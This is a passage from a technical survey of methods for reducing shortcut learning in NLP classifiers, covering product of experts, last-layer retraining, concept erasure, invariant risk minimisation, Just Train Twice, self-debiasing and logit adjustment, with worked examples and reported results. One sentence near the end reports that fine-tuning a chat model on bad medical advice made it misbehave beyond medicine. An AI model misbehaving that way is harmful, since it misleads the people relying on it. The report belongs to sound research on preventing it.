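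A developer who can describe a shortcut can build a model that uses nothing else. For the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a small linear classifier on measures such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then trained the main model together with this bias-only model, in what is called a product of experts:

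combined probability of a class ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

The loss depends on the combined probability, but only the main model's parameters change. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model. Suppose there are two classes and the main model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. The last column shows 1 minus the combined probability, which is how strongly the example pushes up the main model's logit for the right class.

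| | Bias-only model | Combined probability | Loss | Push on the main model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-aligned example | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Bias-conflicting example | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| Either example, standard training | – | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The main model learns little from the bias-aligned example because the bias-only model already classifies it correctly. The bias-conflicting example affects the main model's training about twelve times as much, whereas standard training treats the two alike. Multiplying the two models' probabilities amounts to adding their logits. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses the logit form in a version for unknown shortcuts, which replaces the hand-built bias-only model with a deliberately weak one.

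On HANS, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method did slightly better on both, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. It weights each training example by 1 minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs on HANS, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

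The simpler method has little effect when the bias-only model gives the right label a similar probability across examples, a weakness that does not show up on HANS. In one artificial dataset, a marker ruled out one of the three labels 97% of the time but did not indicate which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. With the marker randomised, the simpler method reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the product of experts and 68.1% with no debiasing.

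Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second marker that showed when the shortcut was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's answer in those cases, so when used alone it avoided the class that the shortcut pointed to instead of ignoring the shortcut. It gave that class a probability of only 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

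Their remedy lets the main model learn how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

combined logit = log(main model's probability) + g × log(bias-only model's probability)

The factor g cannot be negative and depends on the text. In the artificial test, it settled near 0 where the shortcut was unreliable and near 1.9 elsewhere, and the over-correction disappeared. But training can also push g close to zero for every text, and the main model then learns the shortcut again. On HANS, this version of BERT scored only 64.0%. A penalty on low values of g raised this to 66.2%, but Clark and colleagues chose its strength on the test data, which favours the method.

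All these versions reduce the amount of useful training data, because the main model learns little from examples that can be classified correctly using the shortcut alone. The model could have learned more about the task from some of those examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the right features as well, so it is often unnecessary to keep the shortcut out of the whole network, as the methods so far assume. On bird photographs in which the background predicted the species, a network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, almost as good as a network trained on balanced data (94.7%).

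Deep Feature Reweighting trains a network in the standard way, then discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. The new layer is trained to minimize the ordinary average loss on that dataset plus a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

A single gradient step shows why balance matters. Suppose the last layer receives two features, each +1 or −1. One represents evidence of a contradiction and always matches the label, while the other represents negation and matches the label in 90% of the original examples. Both weights start at zero, so every example has a probability of 0.5. A step of size 1 on the original data raises the evidence weight to 0.5 and the negation weight to 0.4. On balanced data, the evidence weight still rises to 0.5. Negation now matches the label only half the time, so the matching and conflicting examples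 have opposite effects on its weight, which stays at zero.

For BERT on MNLI, Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.1%. On Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%, a loss that a platform trying to catch toxic comments might not accept.

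The group labels come from validation data, which most other methods also use to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on held-out examples worked much better than reusing the training set, probably because the network has already fitted the training examples, so its features look more reliable on them than they are. To use more of the data, they trained the last layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The procedure has one setting to tune and takes minutes once the network has turned the texts into features.

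A new last layer can use only the features the network has already learned. In one artificial image task, each picture of a car or truck had a handwritten digit above it. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly, the network did not learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably. It did learn them well enough when the digit was right 99% of the time. A few bias-conflicting examples in the original training data can therefore be essential, even if standard training seems to ignore them.

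### Erasing a direction from the representation

Concept erasure also works on the features, but it removes information instead of giving it less weight. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, such as gender, from the embeddings. It then removes the direction *w* that the classifier uses:

new embedding = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) × *w*

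For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (2, 1), the new embedding is (0.8, −0.6), and its product with *w* is zero. A new linear classifier can often still predict the attribute from other directions, so INLP repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' means. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as INLP did and changed the similarities between other words less, although INLP did better on one test of word associations.

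*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. A linear score then has the same average in every group. For two groups, the method of the same name equalises the means like this:

new embedding = *x* − δ × s(*x*)

Here δ is the difference between the two group means, and s(*x*) is a linear estimate of the group from the whole embedding. This estimate is scaled so that its average differs by 1 between the groups. Subtracting δ × s(*x*) therefore makes the two means equal, and LEACE proves that no other linear edit with this effect changes the embeddings less on average.

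Two kinds of information survive INLP. The first is any pattern that a linear classifier cannot use. For example, if a feature is always 0 for women and equally often −1 and +1 for men, its mean is 0 for both groups, but squaring it separates them perfectly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such patterns with small neural networks in place of INLP's linear classifiers.

The other is information about the group among examples with the same label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some of it must remain if the label and the group are associated and a linear classifier can still do the task. For example, in the invented data from the first section, 16% of the men and 4% of the women are surgeons. If a linear score is higher by d for surgeons than for other people of the same gender, the surgeons raise the men's average by 0.16d and the women's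 by 0.04d. Erasure makes the two averages equal, so women must score 0.12d higher than men in the same occupation. The score now reveals gender within each occupation, and a classifier with one threshold for everyone would wrongly label more women than men as surgeons.

The offset grows with the association. In a set of chest X-rays that He and colleagues used, a collapsed lung appeared in about 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without, so the offset is 0.77d. Suppose a score ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 90% of the time when both or neither have a tube. Their formula predicts that after erasure this rate falls to 62% when only the sick patient has a tube.

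He and colleagues propose erasing only the differences between groups within each label. A linear classifier can then learn about the group only through its link with the label. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and left about as much group information within each label as LEACE did. All their experiments used images, and the guarantees are exact only for the data used to compute the erasure.

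Fine-tuning a text classifier after erasure changes its embeddings and can bring the erased attribute back. This may be one reason why removing a gender direction from the pretrained model had so little effect in Steed and colleagues' experiments. Erasing the attribute from an already fine-tuned classifier, just before its last layer, avoids this problem.

### Using sources where the shortcut varies

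Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two environments, such as different websites, in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. It does not need group labels or a description of the shortcut. IRM tries to learn features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

The practical version multiplies all the logits by a factor *w* that stays at 1 and penalises any slope in the loss with respect to it:

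IRM loss = Σ over environments [loss + λ × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)²]

If the slope is not zero in an environment, larger or smaller logits would work better there, so the classifier is not the best one for that environment. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, and a genuine feature is right 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has its lowest total loss when its confidence is 80%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The table shows the losses summed over the two environments, with λ set to 100.

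| Feature used | Loss | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Genuine feature | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Standard training would produce a model that relies on the shortcut, because doing so gives a lower loss. IRM would produce a model that relies on the genuine feature, because 75% confidence matches that feature's accuracy in both environments.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this works for shortcuts that arise in three different ways:

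- **Label-generated:** the label itself produces the shortcut. The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text, and it matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden factor influences both the label and the shortcut. The inserted word reflected this factor with an error rate of 1% or 10%.
- **Selection:** the way examples enter the dataset creates the link. The researchers left the texts unchanged and chose examples so that, for instance, 70% or 90% were either long romance plots or short thriller plots.

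The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covered, and whether a plot summary belonged to a thriller or a romance. Each shortcut was completely reversed at test time.

| Shortcut and task | Accuracy lost in distribution | Standard, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-generated, reviews | 5.6 points | 11.7% | 67.2% |
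| Label-generated, news | 4.1 | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated, plots | 2.2 | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding, reviews | 3.6 | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding, news | 11.7 | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding, plots | 2.2 | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection, reviews | 5.5 | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection, news | 4.5 | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection, plots | 7.8 | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. Real shortcuts rarely reverse completely, so whether the gain justifies the loss depends on the share of reversed texts a deployed classifier receives. On a mixture of the two kinds of test data, IRM would have a net gain once about 4% of the texts were reversed in the most favourable case (label-generated, plots) and about 36% in the least favourable (selection, news).

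The confounding results are less certain than the rest. Grunenwald and colleagues also report a search over values of λ, in which standard training beat every version of IRM on reversed data in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise. On news with no label noise, for example, standard training scored 87.5% and IRM at most 84.5%. The paper nevertheless describes IRM as consistently ahead. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not normally have.

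The penalty only has an effect if the environments differ. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM did no better than standard training. A small difference often led to some improvement, and larger differences generally helped more.

### Invariance with gender and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues then used Bias in Bios, where the link between gender and occupation is already in the data. They trained classifiers on ten pairs of occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as physician and nurse. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the typical gender for their occupation, and in the other, 80% did. Everyone in the test data had the less typical gender. Average accuracy rose from 43.35% with standard training to 78.78% with IRM.

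IRM raised accuracy more for the five pairs of occupations with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%). When two occupations involve similar work, gender is a relatively more useful clue, so standard training relies on it more. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

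These conditions are much harsher than those in the original dataset. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the wording of the biographies would otherwise have predicted occupation too well for gender to matter much. In a single run with six occupations instead of two, standard training still reached 70.6% after the reversal. The jump from 43% to 79% shows that IRM can weaken a very strong gender shortcut, but an ordinary occupation classifier would probably gain much less.

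Actor names in film reviews are a harder case, because the language model already has associations with them. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. They put Freeman in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They tested three versions of each review: unchanged, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the misleading name.

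| | Standard | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 75 | λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over all three versions | 73.9% | 74.5% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Points lost when a negative review names Freeman | 22.1 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Points lost when a positive review names Sandler | 15.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Average of the two losses | 18.6 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

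A stronger penalty reduced the average reliance on the names, but beyond λ = 10 it also reduced accuracy. Choosing λ by the average alone would be a mistake. At λ = 100, naming Sandler made the classifier more accurate on positive reviews, so it had started to associate his name with them, while the accuracy loss on negative reviews was larger than at λ = 75. The best λ also depends on how common the shortcut is. When a quarter of the reviews contained one of the names, λ = 50 improved accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

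For all these classifiers, Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear layer on top. This isolates the effect of the penalty, but a fully fine-tuned network has far more parameters and might keep the penalty low on its training data while still using the shortcut. They did not compare IRM with Group DRO or the other methods in this section.

The hardest part of using IRM in practice may be finding suitable environments. The researchers built theirs to differ only in the strength of the shortcut. They cite a 2021 study by Dranker and others that found little benefit from using MNLI's natural genres as environments, while environments built around a known bias worked better. If developers have to know the bias to build the environments, IRM loses much of its advantage over methods that need group labels.

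Natural sources also differ in how common each label is. If 5% of comments are toxic on one site and 20% on another, the same words should lead to different probabilities of toxicity on the two sites, even if people write toxic comments in the same way on both. IRM would then penalise the genuine signs of toxicity along with the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

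## Dynamic debiasing when the shortcuts are not known

Developers often don't know which shortcuts a dataset contains, so they can't label the groups, model the shortcut or pick suitable environments. Dynamic debiasing instead uses the model's mistakes early in training as a sign of which examples conflict with a shortcut, and gives those examples more weight.

### Why early mistakes are informative

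The approach assumes that a network learns shortcuts before it learns the task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this on pictures of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained on these pictures to name the digit scored only 50% once colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% after training on unbiased pictures. When the task was to name the colour instead, the link between colour and digit did no harm. The shortcut was a problem only where it was easier to learn than the task, which agrees with Hall and colleagues' finding on amplification. In the harmful case, the loss quickly fell to zero on bias-aligned pictures, where colour matched the digit, but on bias-conflicting pictures, where it did not, the loss rose before it began to fall.

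BERT behaves similarly. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a number to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI. In 60% to 90% of those cases, the number was a code for the correct label. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT scored 100% on test examples with the right code and close to 0% on those with a wrong one.

Small models pick up natural shortcuts too. *Learning from others' mistakes* trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on MNLI. TinyBERT correctly classified 99.8% of the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule works, but only 0.4% of those where it fails. The paper also examined by hand 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got confidently wrong. TinyBERT had labelled 46% of them contradictions, nearly always because of a negation word, and 51% entailments, mostly with high word overlap. These are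 the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI, and TinyBERT learned both without either being specified in advance.

A shortcut made of many faint clues, such as the wording that reveals gender after scrubbing, may not stand out so clearly.

### Just Train Twice

The simplest of these methods, *Just Train Twice* (JTT), uses the mistakes once:

1. Train an identification model in the standard way, but stop early.
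2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this set in the standard way.

The error set identifies the groups only roughly. On MNLI, the worst group was neutral hypotheses with a negation word, which made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. The error set included 67% of this group, so it must have contained about 30% of all the training data. With λ = 5, the group would make up about 1.7% of the new training set, and no value of λ could raise its share above 2.2%.

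Contradictions with a negation word, which the shortcut gets right, appeared in the error set at only a fifth of their usual rate, so upweighting the set makes negation a weaker sign of contradiction. The mix of groups in the error set seems to matter more than the particular examples. In an experiment with bird photographs, the researchers replaced each example in the set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%.

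### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train two networks together and update the example weights at every step. They deliberately bias one network with a loss function that multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore learns more from examples it already predicts well, which early in training are mostly those where the shortcut gives the correct label.

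The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with this weight on each example:

weight = biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + main model's loss)

Suppose the biased model gives the correct label of a bias-conflicting example a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.3, and the main model has a loss of 0.7 on the same example. The example's weight is 2.3/(2.3 + 0.7), or 0.77. A bias-aligned example with losses of 0.1 in the biased model and 0.3 in the main model has a weight of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, so the bias-conflicting example counts about three times as much.

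This worked well on images. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training pictures, accuracy on unbiased test pictures rose from 35% to 63%. The results on text, which come from the researchers who developed JTT, are weaker:

| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | Civil Comments, worst group | Civil Comments, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
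| Learning from Failure | 70.2% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

JTT comes closer to Group DRO on Civil Comments than on MNLI, but the researchers note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels of Civil Comments does about as well as Group DRO. JTT's error set was about 11% of the data, roughly the share of comments that are toxic. Much of JTT's gain on this dataset may therefore come from correcting the class imbalance, which doesn't require finding hidden shortcuts.

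### Weak learners and self-debiasing

For language understanding, researchers have mostly combined a weak model with a method designed for known shortcuts. *Learning from others' mistakes* uses TinyBERT as the weak model in a product of experts. BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where the rule works and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MNLI data. Adding back some of the standard loss raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on the pairs where the rule fails to 41.4%.

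Utama and colleagues get the weak model by training a copy of BERT on very little data, a method they call self-debiasing. For MNLI, they trained it on 2,000 examples for three epochs. They looked for a copy that was right on 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples and gave most of its answers with over 90% confidence. The main model then learns less from the examples that this copy classifies correctly with high confidence.

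Self-debiasing with a product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same as the 67.9% for a version built around the known overlap shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary data fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, because the weak copy flags several shortcuts at once and leaves less data to learn from. The drop was larger for recognising duplicate questions, where the F1 score for duplicates in ordinary data fell from 87.9 to 77.4.

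To limit this loss, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the weak model's probabilities during training. They raise each one to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, then rescale them to add up to 1. With three labels, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.83, so a weight of 1 minus that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.17. In the product of experts, this brought ordinary accuracy back up to 81.9% but lowered accuracy on HANS to 66.8%. When they let the power fall to zero on the duplicate-question task, the gains disappeared, so BERT can still pick up shortcuts late in training.

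Debiasing can work better when it doesn't target a named shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with a variant that discourages overconfidence on examples flagged as biased, then tested them on four other inference datasets. Targeting word overlap alone lowered accuracy on two of the four, while self-debiasing raised it on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. However, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) found that the weak-learner method improved average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets for six tasks by only 0.2 points.

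In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the bias model from the main model's early layers and train both together, so they don't need a separate weak model.

### Debiasing contrastive learning

Reducing the weight of biased examples does not necessarily remove the shortcut from a model's representations. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, trained small classifiers to detect shortcuts from BERT's representations. For word overlap in MNLI, these classifiers were 88.8% accurate after standard training, 90.4% after reweighting and 92.4% after a product of experts. Both methods improved accuracy on HANS, even though the shortcut was easier to detect. The classifiers' accuracy also changed from epoch to epoch, in different ways for different shortcuts.

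Debiasing contrastive learning (DCT) acts on the representations directly. For each training example, it chooses two kinds of comparison:

- **Positives** have the same label but a different bias. DCT takes them from examples that TinyBERT got wrong with at least 60% confidence, and picks those least similar to the current example.
- **Negatives** have a different label but a similar bias. DCT picks the example closest to the current one in TinyBERT's representations, and adds others from a queue of recent examples.

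For an entailed pair with high word overlap, a positive might be an entailed pair containing "never", and the negative a pair with high overlap that is not entailed. With one of each, the extra loss reduces to:

contrastive loss = (similarity to the negative − similarity to the positive) / τ

Lyu and colleagues set τ to 0.04, so even small differences in similarity matter. Lowering this loss moves the positive closer and the negative further away, which makes word overlap less useful for telling examples apart. The method saves a copy of TinyBERT after each epoch of its training and uses the copy from the matching epoch to choose negatives, so the choice of negatives changes as the bias does.

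DCT raised accuracy on HANS from 61.2% to 68.3% and left accuracy on ordinary test data at 84.2%. A product of experts using the same TinyBERT reached 67.3% on HANS but lost 2.5 points on ordinary test data. The detectors' accuracy for word overlap fell only to 85.4%, so DCT removed little of the shortcut.

Choosing negatives at random instead lowered the HANS result to 65.8%, which shows that similar negatives help. Lyu and colleagues did not test a version that chose the negatives once and kept them, so it is unclear whether they need to change every epoch.

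### Dynamic balanced sampling on SNLI

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, combines rewritten examples with a training set that changes every epoch. The method starts by scoring each pair of adjacent words in the hypotheses for each label:

score = log(number of times the pair appears with the label) × log[P(label | pair) / P(label)]

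In SNLI, "nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8.2. "In the" appears 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, and scores about 2.2. An older score that uses the raw count instead of its logarithm ranks "in the" first, although the phrase is a weak predictor of the label.

GPT-5-mini then edits the premise slightly so that the correct label changes, but leaves the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about boys on a trampoline. The edited premise puts the trampoline inside, so the hypothesis contradicts it. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must both approve each edit. Each hypothesis now appears with two different labels, so the phrase "nobody is" no longer predicts contradiction among the edited pairs.

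The last stage fine-tunes ELECTRA-Small, a small BERT-like model already trained on SNLI. Every epoch uses the same 14,631 original examples and the edited version of each, plus 29,262 other SNLI examples, newly sampled each time. The learning rate is one-fiftieth of the original, so the model changes slowly. Consistency is the share of test pairs in which the model classifies both the original and the edited version correctly.

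| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on original and edited examples | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then the edited pairs alone | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the edited pairs and a changing sample | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The whole 17.5-point gain in consistency comes from the edited pairs. The changing sample of ordinary examples reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.3 points to one. Román Jaimes did not compare the changing sample with a fixed one of the same size, so a fixed sample might work as well.

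The test pairs also come from the same process as the training pairs. Neither set contains any neutral edited examples, so a model could improve partly by learning to answer "neutral" less often. A test on HANS would have been more convincing. The method is also less general than JTT, because the score finds only pairs of adjacent words. Because the sampling is random, the training mix doesn't change based on the model's mistakes.

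### Mislabelled and difficult examples

A model can fail on an example because the example contradicts a shortcut, because it is hard, or because its label is wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. Suppose both networks in Learning from Failure have a loss of 2.3 on a mislabelled comment. The comment gets a weight of 0.5, twice that of the bias-aligned example above, and keeps it unless one of the networks memorises the wrong label. In toxicity data, where annotators often disagree, many of the upweighted comments could be ones whose labels are disputed.

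Requiring the weak model to be confident helps up to a point. In DCT, accuracy on HANS was 66.3% with a confidence threshold of 40%, 68.3% with 60% and 64.9% with 80%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a low threshold lets in errors unrelated to bias, and a high one leaves too few examples. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that badly calibrated weights can make training unstable or put too much emphasis on narrow signals.

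Gradients might better separate mislabeled examples from bias-conflicting ones. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) compares each training example's gradient with the gradient from held-out data, and reduces the example's weight if the two point in different directions. Training on a mislabeled example should rarely improve performance on held-out data, whereas training on a bias-conflicting example should improve it if the held-out data contain similar examples. The method is designed for step-by-step reasoning, so its value for classifiers is uncertain.

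### Too few mistakes, or unstable ones

If the identification model fits all its training data, the error set is empty and JTT becomes standard training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this as a way JTT can fail. On the bird photographs, JTT worked well when the identification model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Self-debiasing largely avoids the problem because the weak copy of BERT predicts labels for examples it was not trained on.

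A stronger weak model can also make the main model overcorrect. *Learning from others' mistakes* replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model, and the product of experts then left the main model little to learn except the exceptions to the shortcuts. The main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but 3% on those where it works and 28% on ordinary MNLI data, which is worse than guessing.

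Upweighting also needs some bias-conflicting examples in the training data. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, removed the ones they could identify from MNLI and trained a large RoBERTa model on the rest. It scored 50.5% on bias-conflicting test examples, and self-debiasing raised this only to 50.7%. With the full training set and no debiasing, the score was 71.9%. Restoring a fifth of the removed examples closed about half of the gap, so a developer whose data lacks such examples would gain more from collecting them than from reweighting.

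Weights that are updated as the model changes can oscillate. Once the model learns the upweighted examples, their loss falls and the weight moves to other examples, so the model can forget the first ones. On the bird photographs, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with a fixed error set. Recomputing the set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered it to 77.1% and 72.1%, but recomputing it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, so slow updates may be safe. An older method that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss was similarly unstable. The worst group made up between 1% and 10% of those examples over the course of training, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set.

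All these methods also add computation to training. JTT trains two models, and if λ were 5 on MNLI, each pass through the enlarged training set would take 2.2 times as long as a pass through the original. Learning from Failure runs two networks at every step. TinyBERT adds little computation by comparison, although DCT has to process the whole training set with each saved copy of TinyBERT.

### The group labels used for tuning

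These methods need no group labels for training, but developers have to choose settings such as λ and the number of epochs. In the JTT experiments, the researchers chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They also tried choosing them by average accuracy, on the bird photographs and on the hair-colour task:

| Method | Birds, tuned on average | Birds, tuned on worst group | Hair colour, tuned on average | Hair colour, tuned on worst group |
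| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |

When their settings were chosen without group labels, both methods had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training whose settings were chosen with those labels (72.6% and 47.2%). Choosing settings by average accuracy favours longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the network fit the shortcut.

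This dependence is easy to miss in published comparisons. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT among the methods without group labels, but gives it the same 69.3% on Civil Comments that the JTT researchers obtained by tuning with those labels. Korakakis and colleagues instead list JTT among the methods that need prior information about groups. Challenge sets can also influence the choice of settings. Lyu and colleagues report DCT with the settings that gave the best accuracy on HANS, and with a threshold of 50% instead of 60%, it would have been slightly behind the product of experts. Self-debiasing is an exception, because Utama and colleagues chose its settings from the training data alone.

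A small number of labels may be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on the birds with 119 labelled validation photographs, but only 76.0% with half as many. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning on the worst group becomes unreliable when validation data are scarce, and that tuning on overall loss is then often safer. Newer methods still use some labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses group labels for 3% of the Civil Comments validation data.

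Another option is to identify the shortcuts automatically and then treat them as known. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose features, tested them, and used the confirmed shortcuts to balance the data for training a new last layer. On Civil Comments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human group labels. Developers can also read the list of features and reject any that are legitimate evidence, which they can't easily do with a list of errors.

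### Models above one billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and models of similar size. InterpoLL, a method from Korakakis and colleagues, uses a small model's mistakes without reweighting the training examples. When the small model classifies an example correctly, InterpoLL mixes into that example's representation up to half of the representation of a misclassified example with the same label. This weakens the shortcut while the main model trains.

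With T5-3B, a model of three billion parameters, InterpoLL raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with very similar wording mean the same thing. Under standard training, T5-3B scored only 1.1 points higher on HANS than the next smaller version, so size alone did little to remove the shortcut. At this scale, Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL only with standard training, not with JTT or self-debiasing.

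*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested its method on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that was not used as a classifier. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model misbehave well beyond medicine. The method finds the unwanted factor without labels and blocks gradient updates that would increase the model's reliance on it. This reduced the misbehaviour about fivefold while preserving performance on the fine-tuning task.

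Many people who use large models can't retrain them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) points out that removing a shortcut during training takes labelled data, access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power.

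## Adjusting a classifier's outputs during and after training

Output adjustment corrects the scores a classifier gives each label, either in the loss during training or after training. The simplest methods shift a label's score by the same amount for every text. This can remove a general preference for one label but not a shortcut, which affects some texts more than others. Correcting a shortcut requires an adjustment that depends on the text or the group.

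### Taking out the class frequencies

A classifier's probability for a label reflects both how well the text fits the label and how common the label was in training. Bayes' rule separates the two:

P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label)

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, revive an old correction that removes the last factor. After training, the developer subtracts a constant from each logit:

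adjusted logit = logit − τ × log(label's share of the training data)

The setting τ is 1 in the basic version. Suppose that 5% of the training comments were toxic and the classifier gives a new comment a 0.30 probability of being toxic. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, while the class frequencies alone would give odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Dividing the first odds by the second gives adjusted odds of 8.1, or a probability of 0.89. The comment is now labeled toxic, although the classifier's original estimate is still 0.30.

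The same constant can go into the loss instead, with the opposite sign. Training then adds the log of each label's share to its logit, and the finished classifier predicts without the addition. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived this loss with τ = 1 and called it balanced softmax:

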